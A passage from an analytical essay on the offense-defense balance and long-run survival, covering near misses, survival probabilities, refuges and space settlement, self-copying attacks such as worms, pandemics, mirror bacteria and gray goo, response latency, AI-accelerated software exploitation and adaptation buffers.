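If the first success would be fatal, defenders have to learn from theory or from near misses. The Manhattan Project relied on theory in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. In 1954, scientists calculated that another bomb, Castle Bravo, would yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not add to the yield. Bostrom remarks that we may be lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first.

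Near misses give defenders more practice. Suppose that in the running example near misses are ten times as common as successes and at first happen once a year on average, and that defenders respond to each one by halving the rate of both. The next event always has a 10 in 11 chance of being a near miss rather than a disaster. A civilization then has a 39 percent chance of surviving ten near misses, and if it does, it will have lasted about 930 years on average. But disaster comes eventually, because these odds never improve.

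If near misses continue at one a year while the risk of disaster halves after each, the chance that disaster never comes is much higher, at about 82 percent. This pattern could occur if defenders kept looking for smaller and earlier signs of trouble as the obvious ones disappeared.

Nuclear history suggests that people learn slowly from near misses, partly because they can't agree on how near they were. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war between one in three and one in two. Bostrom cites a study in which Lundgren estimated that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, while the scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the risk was always very low. Decades of fear produced only limited disarmament. Governments did better with the ozone layer, agreeing in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals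 that were destroying it.

A warning shot, meaning an attack that does visible but survivable harm, is harder to dispute. Bostrom thinks the public would probably support even drastic surveillance after a few great cities were destroyed, but that without such evidence the will to act may never develop. There may be no warning shot from the weapons that most need an early response, because their first use would not be survivable.

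### The condition for long-run survival

If harm is unbounded, a civilization survives only as long as no attack succeeds. Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the risks in successive years, each assuming survival until then. The chance of surviving forever is

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

As long as no single year's risk is 100 percent, this product is above zero exactly when the yearly risks add up to a finite sum. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the continuous-time version, in which the chance of survival is e^(−R) and R is the total of all future risk. The table compares three risk paths that start at 0.1 percent a year.

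| Yearly risk | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 1 million years | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 37% | almost 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% divided by the number of the century | 75% | 38% | 0% |
| Halves every century | 82% | 82% | 82% |

On the middle path, the risk is 0.1 percent a year in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. The risk keeps falling, but so slowly that the total grows without limit. On the last path, the risks add up to about 10 percent for the first century, 5 percent for the second and 20 percent for all time, so the chance that the event never happens is e^(−0.2), or about 82 percent.

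*What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the philosopher Toby Ord's term for a state in which the risk to humanity's long-term potential is low and stays low. In this state, the yearly risk must either keep trending downward or be extremely low and roughly stable. The middle path shows that a downward trend isn't always enough. A stable risk also rules out surviving forever, but may be acceptable in practice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural hazards have less than one chance in 870,000 of destroying humanity in a given year. At exactly that rate, humanity would have a 32 percent chance of lasting another million years.

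In the running example, the yearly risk is almost 10 percent. To start at 0.1 percent, the defender would have to cut each attack's success probability from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. If a layer that stops nine attacks in ten costs about $33,000 per attempt, as in the earlier illustration, each further halving of that probability would cost only about $10,000 per attempt, or $1 million a year. To halve it every century, the defender would have to raise annual spending by $1 million each century. But if all the layers shared a flaw that let through one attack in ten million, the yearly risk would never fall below one in 100,000, and the chance of surviving forever would be zero.

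Halting technological progress would not satisfy the condition either, because the risk would stay at whatever level existing technology creates. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster progress can make survival more likely by shortening the dangerous stages. A civilization that spends 1,000 years at a risk of 0.1 percent a year has a 37 percent chance of surviving. If it passes through the same stages in 500 years, the chance is 61 percent. The comparison assumes that the yearly risk depends on the level of technology and that protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones. If each new invention brings its own risk whenever it arrives, speed alone makes no difference.

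Speed also can help only if later stages are safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think later stages may be safer, because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. That is a reason for hope, but the argument depends on governments making sensible choices about risk.

### Stockpiles, refuges and settlement

A defender can reduce the maximum damage from one attack instead of stopping more attacks. Stockpiles of food, medicine and spare parts can make an otherwise permanent collapse temporary if they last longer than the disruption. Refuges, such as sealed and supplied shelters with people living in them, could let humanity survive an attack that killed everyone outside.

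Suppose that each successful attack in the running example kills everyone outside the refuges and has a 10 percent chance of destroying any given refuge. If refuges fail independently and survivors rebuild everything before the next attack, one refuge extends humanity's expected lifetime from ten years to 100, and three extend it to 10,000. But if one successful attack in 100 destroys every refuge at once, the expected lifetime cannot exceed 1,000 years, however many refuges there are.

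Refuges don't protect the billions of people outside them, so an attack like this would still far exceed Bostrom's threshold. Their value depends on why one cares about limiting the maximum harm. People who follow the philosopher Derek Parfit consider killing everyone far worse than killing half, because it also eliminates all future generations. For them, a refuge with a few thousand people could be very valuable. It would have little value to someone concerned mainly with people alive today.

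In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) works out how many copies of something must exist for it to have a chance of lasting forever. His example is data on hard drives, each with a 50 percent chance of failing in any year. If the owner adds one drive a year and replaces any that fail, the data has a 29 percent chance of surviving forever. If there is even a small constant chance that all the drives fail together, that falls to zero. He gives the example of a giant comet, a risk shared by every refuge on Earth.

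Settlement beyond Earth could remove some of these shared risks. Suppose each settlement has a constant 0.1 percent yearly risk of destroying itself and founds a new one every 500 years on average. The chance that a single settlement and all its descendants eventually die out is the rate of loss divided by the rate of founding, 0.001/0.002, or one half. If the civilization starts with ten settlements, the chance that they and all their descendants die out is one half to the tenth power, or about 0.1 percent. The civilization would probably last forever, even though every settlement eventually failed.

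Dispersal would also let civilization learn from disasters again, because survivors could study what had destroyed their neighbors. Eubanks compares this with natural selection, in which many varied copies survive by trial and error. A single civilization has to predict every fatal danger before meeting it. But the calculation holds only if settlements fail independently and keep finding room for new ones.

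### Does distance protect at technological maturity?

A mature civilization could settle other stars, but it would also have the best weapons that physics allows. Bostrom leaves open the possibility that destruction would keep its advantage even then.

Distance between settlements could limit the harm of one attack, because nothing travels faster than light and a weapon would take years to reach another star. An attacker who wanted to kill everyone would have to reach every settlement, including those founded while the weapons were on their way. Eventually the expansion of the universe would carry distant galaxies so far apart that nothing sent from one could ever reach another. Settlements within the solar system would be much less secure, because a spacecraft can already reach Mars in months.

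However, even distant settlements can have little warning of an attack. A projectile traveling at 99 percent of the speed of light would reach a settlement ten light-years away only 37 days after the light from its launch. An attacker could also send a weapon design or a harmful program that copies itself by radio, at the speed of light.

Distance also doesn't protect a settlement from its own inhabitants. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, so each settlement might discover the same fatal invention, and their failures would then not be independent. If settlements lasted only ten years on average, like the civilization in the running example, each would have to found more than one successor every ten years for the civilization to have any chance of lasting, which seems impossible between stars.

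Distance is therefore likely to protect settlements well against accidents and local attackers, but poorly against a danger that every settlement creates for itself. It would also make surveillance by a central authority impractical. A report of an attack at a settlement ten light-years away would take ten years to arrive, and an order to stop it would take another ten, so each settlement would have to police itself.

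## What happens when an attack copies itself?

An attacker who releases a pathogen or a computer worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next) needs to supply only the first copy. The victims' bodies or computers make the rest. The harm then depends on how far the attack spreads, which may have little to do with how much money or effort the attacker put in.

Suppose one of the $1 million attempts in the running example puts a worm on a single computer. Each infected computer then infects three others, and cleaning each computer costs the defender $1,000.

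| Rounds of spread | Computers infected so far | Cost of cleaning them | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 364 | $0.36 million | 2.7:1 |
| 10 | 88,573 | $89 million | 1:89 |
| 15 | 21.5 million | $21.5 billion | 1:21,500 |

The ratio favors defense after five rounds and offense after ten, although neither side has changed its technology and the attacker has spent nothing more. Counting the 999 failures that come before an average success would make every ratio in the table 1,000 times higher, but the ratio would still fall nearly 60,000-fold from the first row to the last.

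Protecting computers in advance doesn't produce a stable ratio either. At $10 each, protection costs $10 million for a million computers and $1 billion for 100 million, while the attack still costs $1 million. In the contest success function, the attacker's investment A hardly matters once it is large enough to produce a working first copy. Starting with two infected computers instead of one gets the worm to any given size less than one round sooner.

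### The reproduction threshold

Epidemiologists describe this kind of spread with the reproduction number R, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. If R is above 1, an outbreak tends to grow. If R is below 1, it dies out. Defenses that block a share b of transmission reduce R to R × (1 − b), which is below 1 when

b > 1 − 1/R

Defenses must block more than two thirds of transmission when R is 3, and more than nine tenths when R is 10. For measles, *Clustering of susceptible individuals within households can drive measles outbreaks* gives an R of 12 to 18, so by the formula 92 to 94 percent of people must be immune. The World Health Organization aims for 95 percent vaccination coverage.

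The next table shows what different levels of defense achieve against a disease with an R of 3. It assumes a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and people who recover stay immune.

| Transmission blocked | R with defenses | New cases in the tenth round | People eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 59,049 | 94% of the population |
| 50% | 1.5 | 58 | 58% of the population |
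| 60% | 1.2 | 6 | 31% of the population |
| 70% | 0.9 | fewer than 1 | 10 people on average |
| 80% | 0.6 | fewer than 1 | 2 or 3 people on average |

Raising the blocked share from 50 to 60 percent slows the outbreak and spares about a quarter of the population, and raising it to 70 percent stops the outbreak. A defense too weak to stop the outbreak still helps here because recovered people become immune, and *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* explains how this immunity lowers R during an epidemic. If victims stayed vulnerable, slowing the spread would mostly postpone the harm.

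Letting people gain immunity through infection also causes a lot of harm. With an R of 3 and no defenses, new infections start to decline once two thirds of people are immune, but so many people are infectious by then that the epidemic goes on to infect 94 percent in total. *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* warns that reaching the threshold doesn't mean an epidemic is over. Vaccinating slightly more than two thirds of people beforehand would have prevented the epidemic.

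Even when R is above 1, an outbreak may die out early by chance. In the simplest model, the probability of this is 1/R for each release, so with an R of 3, one release in three dies out. If an attacker makes ten independent releases, the chance that all of them die out is about one in 59,000.

### Gaps in coverage

The formula can be misleading when unprotected people live close together. Suppose ten equal towns have little contact with one another. In nine of them 85 percent of people are immune, and in the tenth only 35 percent are. Average immunity is 80 percent, which is above the two thirds needed when R is 3. But in the tenth town each infection causes 1.95 others, and an outbreak would infect about half the residents.

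Measles outbreaks still occur in regions that have reached the 95 percent vaccination target, and pockets of unvaccinated people are one likely reason. *Characterizing the impact of spatial clustering of susceptibility for measles elimination* recommends that countries with high vaccination rates shift their attention to local targets. *The role of vaccination coverage, individual behaviors, and the public health response* simulated California and found that 80 percent coverage prevented large outbreaks when immunity was least clustered, but preventing them at every level of clustering took about 95 percent. The simulation also included contact tracing by health workers, which may explain why 80 percent was sometimes enough.

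Computer networks have similar pockets. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malicious software aimed at Ukraine, through accounting software that firms there used to file taxes. It reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) reports that Microsoft had already released a patch for the main flaw that NotPetya exploited. But NotPetya could infect an unpatched computer, collect passwords there and use them to get into patched ones, so a company that had patched most of its machines could still lose nearly all of them.

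Crosignani and colleagues list eight large companies whose reported losses from NotPetya add up to about $1.8 billion. They estimate that these companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion because they couldn't get the goods and services they needed. If NotPetya cost $10 million (a purely illustrative figure), each dollar spent on the attack caused $1.50 of damage to the least affected company, about $180 to all eight combined, and about $910 with their customers included. The attackers also saved money by using a sophisticated tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group had leaked.

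The White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history (Fortune, 2018). CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* cites worldwide cost estimates of up to $10 billion. The eight companies and their customers lost nearly that much, and their losses don't include those of any firm in Ukraine, where the attack did the most harm. The estimates may therefore leave out much of the indirect damage.

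Even so, the harm had limits. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 45,000 computers in ten days and handled 80 percent of its usual volume by hand in the meantime. The advertising firm WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because it had never fully connected its systems. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant losses among the customers' own customers, and many of the affected firms later found additional suppliers.

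### When defenders can't reach the threshold

Repairing computers can eventually stop a worm, but some attacks might spread through places that no defender can protect. The clearest candidate is mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet. Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed molecules and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse.

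Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warn in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria could probably evade many of the immune defenses of humans, animals and plants. They would also resist the viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The 38 scientists who signed the warning could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. Most of them had initially doubted that the risk was serious, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria.

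If they are right, neither immunity among survivors nor natural enemies would reliably bring R below 1. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but Adamala and colleagues see no way to deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems. A hospital could save its patients cheaply while the bacteria kept spreading in soil and wild animals, so the cost ratio for each patient would favor defense even though defense was failing worldwide.

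The value of R is unknown because nobody has observed a mirror bacterium. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that it would have fewer nutrients available to it than ordinary bacteria. British science advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might also make it harder for the bacteria to infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. These are real reasons for doubt, but testing the question outside the laboratory could itself start the disaster.

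Laboratory safeguards aren't enough either. Scientists might make the bacteria dependent on a substance that doesn't occur in nature, but evolution or human error could defeat that dependence, and other people could later make a version without it. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommend that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows they would be safe. They would not restrict research on individual mirror molecules, since these can't reproduce and some may be useful as medicines.

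There is still time to act on this advice, since Adamala and colleagues think the ability to make mirror life is at least a decade away. Two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. In July 2026 the research organization RAND published a strategy to stop anyone from creating mirror life. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) calls prevention "the only reliable defense." According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND recommends that the United States work openly with China and other scientific powers because secrecy would be infeasible and destabilizing. RAND also expects that some scientists may go ahead because they reject the warnings or think they can control the risk, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse.

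So far the policy response consists mostly of proposals. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments had not yet set out policies on mirror life. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* adds that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which merely to monitor.

### What limits growth

Nothing can copy itself without materials, energy and somewhere to put its waste heat. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, worked out how these limits would affect microscopic machines that turn living things into copies of themselves, a scenario often called "gray goo." If only copying speed mattered, the descendants of one machine that copied itself every 100 seconds could consume all life on Earth in about two hours.

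Distance would slow self-copying machines. If they drifted on the wind from a single place, they would need about a month to cover the planet, though an attacker could shorten that by releasing them in many places. A shortage of materials might slow them too. The designs Freitas examined need so much sulfur that copying could take up to 41 times as long.

Heat is a stricter limit. Freitas assumes that making a kilogram of machines releases about 100 megajoules. To avoid warming the Earth by more than about 4°C, the machines would then have to spread their work over some 20 months. Faster machines would produce more heat, which satellites could detect sooner.

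Most of these limits would give defenders time without reducing the total harm. Plant regrowth is an exception, because it works more like the reproduction threshold. Freitas estimates that machines would have to consume between 0.4 and 10 percent of living matter each year to outpace it. Airborne machines that lived on sunlight would slow down once they shaded one another, but by then they would have darkened the sky. This could happen perhaps only three and a half hours after the dimming became detectable.

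The heat limit is least certain at technological maturity. Freitas cites a theoretical estimate by Eric Drexler, a pioneer of the field, that very efficient machines might release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. At that efficiency, the machines could finish in about 15 hours with the same warming. Freitas knew of no design that efficient, but a technologically mature civilization would have one if physics allows it.

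He also gives a rule for how much defense is enough. Defensive machines can hold the attackers' numbers steady if

defenders' mass ≥ attackers' mass × (time to destroy one attacker / time for an attacker to copy itself)

If a defensive machine can destroy an attacker in 10 seconds and an attacker takes 100 seconds to copy itself, one ton of defensive machines can hold back ten tons of attackers. If the attackers then double 20 more times, which takes about 33 minutes, the defense would need about a million tons of machines, still a tenth of the attackers' mass. Freitas therefore wants defensive machines built in advance. He also recommends constant satellite monitoring for unusual heat and an immediate moratorium on experiments with machines that forage and copy themselves. Satellites that look for heat would intrude on people's lives much less than monitoring everyone who might build such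 a machine.

A May 2000 mailing-list reply, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, objects that even if every calculation is correct, the same technology would first produce better fighter aircraft and large numbers of nuclear weapons. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that trying to block the research altogether would fail and would mainly slow down responsible people working on defenses. This argument is weaker for mirror bacteria because, according to Adamala and colleagues, scientists can study countermeasures without making the organism.

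### Defenses that spread

Defenders can also pay once and copy the result. Suppose that a software company spends $1 million on a repair and sends it to 100 million computers at a cent each, for a total of $2 million. Protecting each computer separately at $10 would cost $1 billion. If the worm has an R of 3 and the computers mix evenly, installing the repair on slightly more than two thirds of them is enough to prevent a large outbreak. The remaining computers benefit too, just as unvaccinated people do when enough of their neighbors are immune.

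A detection network can lower R too. If an infected computer infects one other computer a day for three days, R is 3. A network that finds and disconnects each infected computer in half a day lowers R to 0.5, even if it never repairs the flaw. This works only if defenders can act that fast.

Automatic updates make it easier to reach the threshold, but many firms reportedly put off updating because they fear it will interfere with their other software. Updates also require customers to trust their suppliers, and NotPetya got into Ukrainian companies through a supplier they trusted. Voluntary coverage may also stop just short of the threshold, because each remaining person gains less from protection as more people are protected.

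### Which definition survives

The cost ratio doesn't work as a definition of offense dominance here, because it changes with every round of spread. It is more useful to compare the cost of defense with what a civilization can afford. Bostrom considers a vulnerability closed when technology makes it "reasonably affordable" to prevent unacceptable damage. If keeping R below 1 costs $1 billion a year, a rich civilization should probably pay it even if an attack costs only $1 million.

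The success probability still measures how often an attack gets its first foothold, but only the damage ceiling reflects how far the attack spreads afterward. Suppose that the one success every ten years in the running example releases a worm into a network of a billion computers, and that repaired computers stay immune. If defenses hold R at 0.9, the worm infects ten computers on average. If slightly weaker defenses leave R at 1.1, the worm usually dies out by chance, but about one time in eleven it infects roughly 176 million computers. The attacker's costs and the chance of a first foothold are the same in both cases.

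Decentralized defense can therefore work very well against a self-copying attack if enough people adopt it and no large cluster of people is left unprotected. A government may have to pay for the last part of the coverage or make it compulsory, but it can do either without watching everyone. Against something like mirror bacteria, any affordable level of coverage may be too low, so the defense has to stop the first copy.

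## What if attacks are faster than the response?

Once an attack has begun, the harm depends on response latency, the time from the start of the attack to an effective countermeasure. Offense is dominant by the measure of tempo if the attack does unacceptable damage before the countermeasure arrives. Even a cheap vaccine that works perfectly can fail by this measure if it arrives after people have already been infected.

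If an attack grows, what matters is the latency divided by the attack's doubling time. This ratio is the number of times the attack doubles before the response, so with latency L and doubling time T the attack grows by a factor of

2^(L/T)

| Response latency | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 6 days | Doubling every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 32 | 6 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 1,024 | 32 | 2 |
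| 60 days | about 1 million | 1,024 | 4 |

A 60-day response is far too slow for the first attack and fast enough for the third. The table's figures apply only while there are still new victims to attack.

In the running example, suppose the one success every ten years puts a worm on a single computer, infections double every hour, and cleaning each computer costs $1,000. The cleanup costs about $1 million, the price of one attempt, if defenders respond in ten hours, and about $1 billion if they respond in twenty.

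If an attack keeps growing, being able to absorb more damage adds little time to respond. If it starts with one infection and doubles every three days, a civilization that can tolerate a million infections has 60 days to respond, and one that can tolerate ten million has 70. Resilience helps more when harm doesn't keep growing. In *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace*, Huntley and Shives cite Gray's comparison of cyberattacks with the bombing of Britain in the Second World War, when the country had prepared to take damage and fight on.

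### Where the time goes

Latency has four parts: detecting the attack, deciding what to do, producing a countermeasure and deploying it. Saving a day in any of them helps equally, so defenders should shorten whichever is easiest.

The slowest part of the response may have little to do with technology. In September 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks on their own, attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure. The attack used two zero-days, according to *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026) gives a breakdown by the security company Symantec: detection took 19 minutes, the response began 19 hours later, and containment took another nine hours. Instant detection would have shortened the total by about 1 percent,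 while an instant decision to respond would have shortened it by two thirds.

Technology can speed up detection and often production. The median time intruders spend in a network before detection fell from 146 days in 2015 to 14 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Deployment is harder to speed up. SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* notes that changing a working system may require staging, backups, approvals and a maintenance window. How quickly an organization makes decisions depends mostly on who has the authority to make them, which it can settle in advance.

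Any part of a response that stays slow matters more as everything else speeds up. Suppose a 30-day response consists of 20 days of work that machines can do and 10 days of human deliberation, and the attack doubles every three days. A new technology then makes both the attack and the machine work ten times faster. The response now takes 12 days, but the attack doubles every 0.3 days, so it doubles 40 times before the response is finished instead of ten. Even though the response is two and a half times faster, the attack grows about a billion times larger than it would have before, if there are enough victims for it to grow that far.

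Criminals have already sped up more than defenders in one respect. Some groups specialize in breaking into networks and handing over access to others, who may encrypt the victim's files for ransom. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of investigations by the security company Mandiant, reports that the median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A defender who used to have a working day to deal with a minor alert may now have no time.

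### Patching against exploitation

Attackers now often exploit a software flaw before a patch for it exists. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Google estimated the average time from patch to exploitation at 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that exploitation came first. A few flaws exploited long before their patches could pull the average down, so it may not describe a typical flaw. But when exploitation comes first, even installing the patch the moment it is released would be too late to prevent the first attacks.

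Patching has meanwhile become slower. Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organizations handled flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited. The median time to patch one fully rose from 32 days to 43, and the share that organizations fully fixed fell from 38 to 26 percent, CyberScoop reports. The ratings firm Moody's found a median of 87 days, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). Organizations had about 50 percent more critical flaws to patch than the year before, which would explain Verizon's figures. The AI models of 2026 can't be the cause, because Verizon's data end in October 2025, as CPO Magazine (2026) points out.

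Evidence from 2026 suggests that attackers are getting faster still. The Zero Day Clock, a dashboard, puts the average time from a flaw's public disclosure to its exploitation at one week in 2025 and one day in 2026. Its forecast of one minute for 2027 is an extrapolation, but individual cases have come close. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the first reported attempts to exploit a flaw called PHP2Shell came 19 minutes after its disclosure in October, and Amazon had detected an attempt four days earlier.

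A campaign against PaperCut, a print-management program, shows the speed and scale that automation can add to attacks. Four days after PaperCut's maker published a security advisory in August, an attacker began building and testing exploits, and broke into the first real victim less than four hours later. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* reports that the campaign compromised 395 organizations in 48 countries. The attacker gained full administrative control at only 12 identified organizations, so many intrusions may have done limited harm.

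Publishing a patch can help attackers because it reveals the flaw it fixes. In a test described in the SC Media commentary, researchers used an AI tool to turn a newly published patch for Drupal, a program for running websites, into a working attack in 51 minutes. A person had to help at one point, but the commentary estimates that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days. Keeping a flaw secret until it is patched is also less useful than it was. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes someone whose AI agents found a flaw before its patch was public "just by knowing roughly what it was about."

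Google had seen attackers exploit only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or one in 431, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). A defender who could pick out the dangerous flaws could patch them first and leave the others for routine maintenance. Picking them out is getting harder as disclosures increase, from about 5,000 in January to more than 10,000 in August. Google also counted more exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 (141) than in all of 2025 (127).

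The best remedy is probably a quick, partial countermeasure until the flaw is patched, such as switching off the affected feature or blocking outside access to it. SC Media's commentary proposes treating "unpatched and mitigated" as a separate state from "unpatched and exposed", and measuring how long an organization takes to reduce the risk as well as to patch. A flaw that takes 43 days to patch would be much less dangerous if the organization could block access to the affected feature within an hour.

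### A vaccine in 100 days

Vaccine developers have a similar problem with much longer delays. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, promotes a goal of having a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognizing a new pandemic threat. The G7 governments backed the goal in 2021, when the record was 326 days, from the publication of the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence on January 11, 2020, to Britain's authorization of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 2.

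Very little of that time went into design. Moderna, which made a similar vaccine, settled on a design two days after the sequence appeared and gave the first volunteer a dose in March. Most of the remaining time went into trials and manufacturing. In poor countries, deployment then took much longer than development, and fewer than one person in ten had received a dose by the end of 2021.

Even a vaccine that met the goal would be too late on its own against a disease whose cases doubled every three days. In 100 days, cases would double 33 times, and a single case would become more cases than there are people. Other measures would have to slow the spread first. If masks, isolation and distancing lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, 1,000 cases would become 32,000 in 100 days and about 80 million in 326 days. Stockpiled masks and a faster vaccine therefore work better together than either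 does alone.

The surest way to save time is to prepare before an outbreak. In 2025 Uganda began a vaccine trial against Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, four days after declaring an outbreak, because candidate doses already existed. Starting a trial does not by itself protect a population, and nobody can stockpile a specific vaccine against a pathogen that an attacker has not yet invented. Developers can still test a general vaccine design on related viruses and build factories in advance.

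### The advantage of moving first

Tempo also matters in Jervis's question about whether it is better to strike first. A surprise attack can destroy the defender's forces before they can fight. In the first few hours of the 1967 war, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Comparing what the two air forces had cost would not have predicted that.

Glaser and Kaufmann treat this first-move advantage separately from their cost ratio. The separation makes sense because conquest can be expensive even when whoever strikes first does much better than whoever waits. But a cost ratio that assumes the defender's forces are ready leaves out surprise attack.

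Suppose an attacker needs $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of forces that are ready to fight, a ratio of 3:1. If a surprise strike destroys three quarters of the defending force and the ratio stays constant, the attacker needs only $750,000 of forces to defeat the rest, plus the cost of the strike. A cost analysis that assumed a ready defender would still give a ratio of 3:1 and find that defense had the advantage. An analyst could calculate a second ratio for a surprised defender, and the gap between the two would measure how much surprise is worth.

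If two rivals can both gain that much from surprise, each has a reason to attack in a crisis even if neither wants a war. Forces that can survive a first strike weaken that reason. Huntley and Shives argue that secrecy makes the problem worse in cyberspace, since states can build offensive tools almost invisibly. Seeing no preparations doesn't reassure peaceful states, and they may acquire such tools themselves as a precaution. A zero-day also loses much of its value once the other side patches it, so its owner has a reason to use it early.

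### Decisions in minutes

When an attack takes seconds or minutes, a defender who waits for a person to approve the response may lose. Whether to let a machine decide depends on how much harm a delay or a false alarm would do.

Suppose one alarm in 100 is real, and waiting for a person to check lets a real attack do $1 million of extra damage. Over 100 alarms, waiting costs $1 million. If the machine disconnects a computer at each alarm, and each mistake costs $1,000, the 99 mistakes cost $99,000, so the defender should let the machine act. If the machine shuts down a hospital's whole network at each alarm, and each mistake costs $100,000, the mistakes cost $9.9 million, so the defender should wait.

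Faster attacks change this calculation because they do more damage during a delay. If waiting let a real attack do $20 million of extra damage, shutting down the hospital's network automatically would be the cheaper policy, even if 99 of every 100 alarms were false. Defenders may therefore automate increasingly drastic decisions without becoming more confident that the system's alarms are correct.

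This reasoning is most dangerous when the response can't be undone. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. A system that could retaliate automatically might have started a nuclear war. Reversible containment is much better suited to automation than retaliation, because a computer disconnected by mistake can be back online in minutes.

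Dick O'Brien, an analyst at Symantec, recommends linking every action by an AI agent to a named human. This helps establish who should answer for a mistake, but it doesn't give that person time to prevent one.

### Adaptation buffers

Defenders can gain much more time if they know what attackers will soon be able to do. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) for the interval between a dangerous AI capability's first appearance and its wide spread, when only a few developers have it and everyone else can prepare. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) for reducing the harm that a given capability does once it has spread, because restricting access gets harder as the number of developers grows.

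Toner bases her case on the rapid fall in the cost of matching any fixed level of AI performance, even as training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, since soil contains traces of uranium. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that real nuclear controls have been enormously costly even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

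Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a new capability, and that researchers could do so by forecasting it earlier, for instance by testing how much AI models help people make biological weapons. She would use the time to train the operators of power grids and other vital services, put new defensive tools into common software, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring.

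The buffer is useful only if it lasts longer than these preparations take. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail the leaders by four to seven months in cyber capability, which gives a rough length for the buffer in hacking. That is enough time for several rounds of patching at Verizon's median of 43 days, but probably not for replacing old industrial machinery. Project Glasswing tried to use such a buffer by giving selected defenders a head start. By November, maintainers had patched only 12 percent of the open-source flaws reported to them, although many of the reports were recent.

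Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. There would also be no buffer if a new technique suddenly made already downloaded models much better at hacking, which could happen. Her approach still seems better than permanent restriction for capabilities that keep getting cheaper, if a workable defense exists. Against something like mirror bacteria, where the known defenses may never be enough, a buffer only gives governments more time to prevent the first release.

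### Central command or local automatic defense?

Defenses that are already in place, such as air filters and firewalls, work with almost no delay because nobody has to decide to use them. During the PaperCut campaign, a firewall stopped at least one attempted attack. Local defenders can also act when an attacker has cut their connection to headquarters. Both advantages favor decentralized defense when attacks are fast.

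The case for a central authority is that it can use what one victim learns to protect the others. Suppose an attacker targets 395 organizations one after another, and each has a 1 percent chance of noticing and stopping the attack. If they defend separately, about 391 fall. If the first to notice can instantly warn and protect the rest, only about 97 fall on average. But if the attacker hits all 395 at once, the warning comes too late to help any of them, so a central warning system also loses value as attacks speed up.

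Central deployment can also spread a mistake quickly. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty automatic update that crashed about 8.5 million computers, even though the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. Sending updates to a few machines first would catch many such errors, but it would also slow the response to real attacks.

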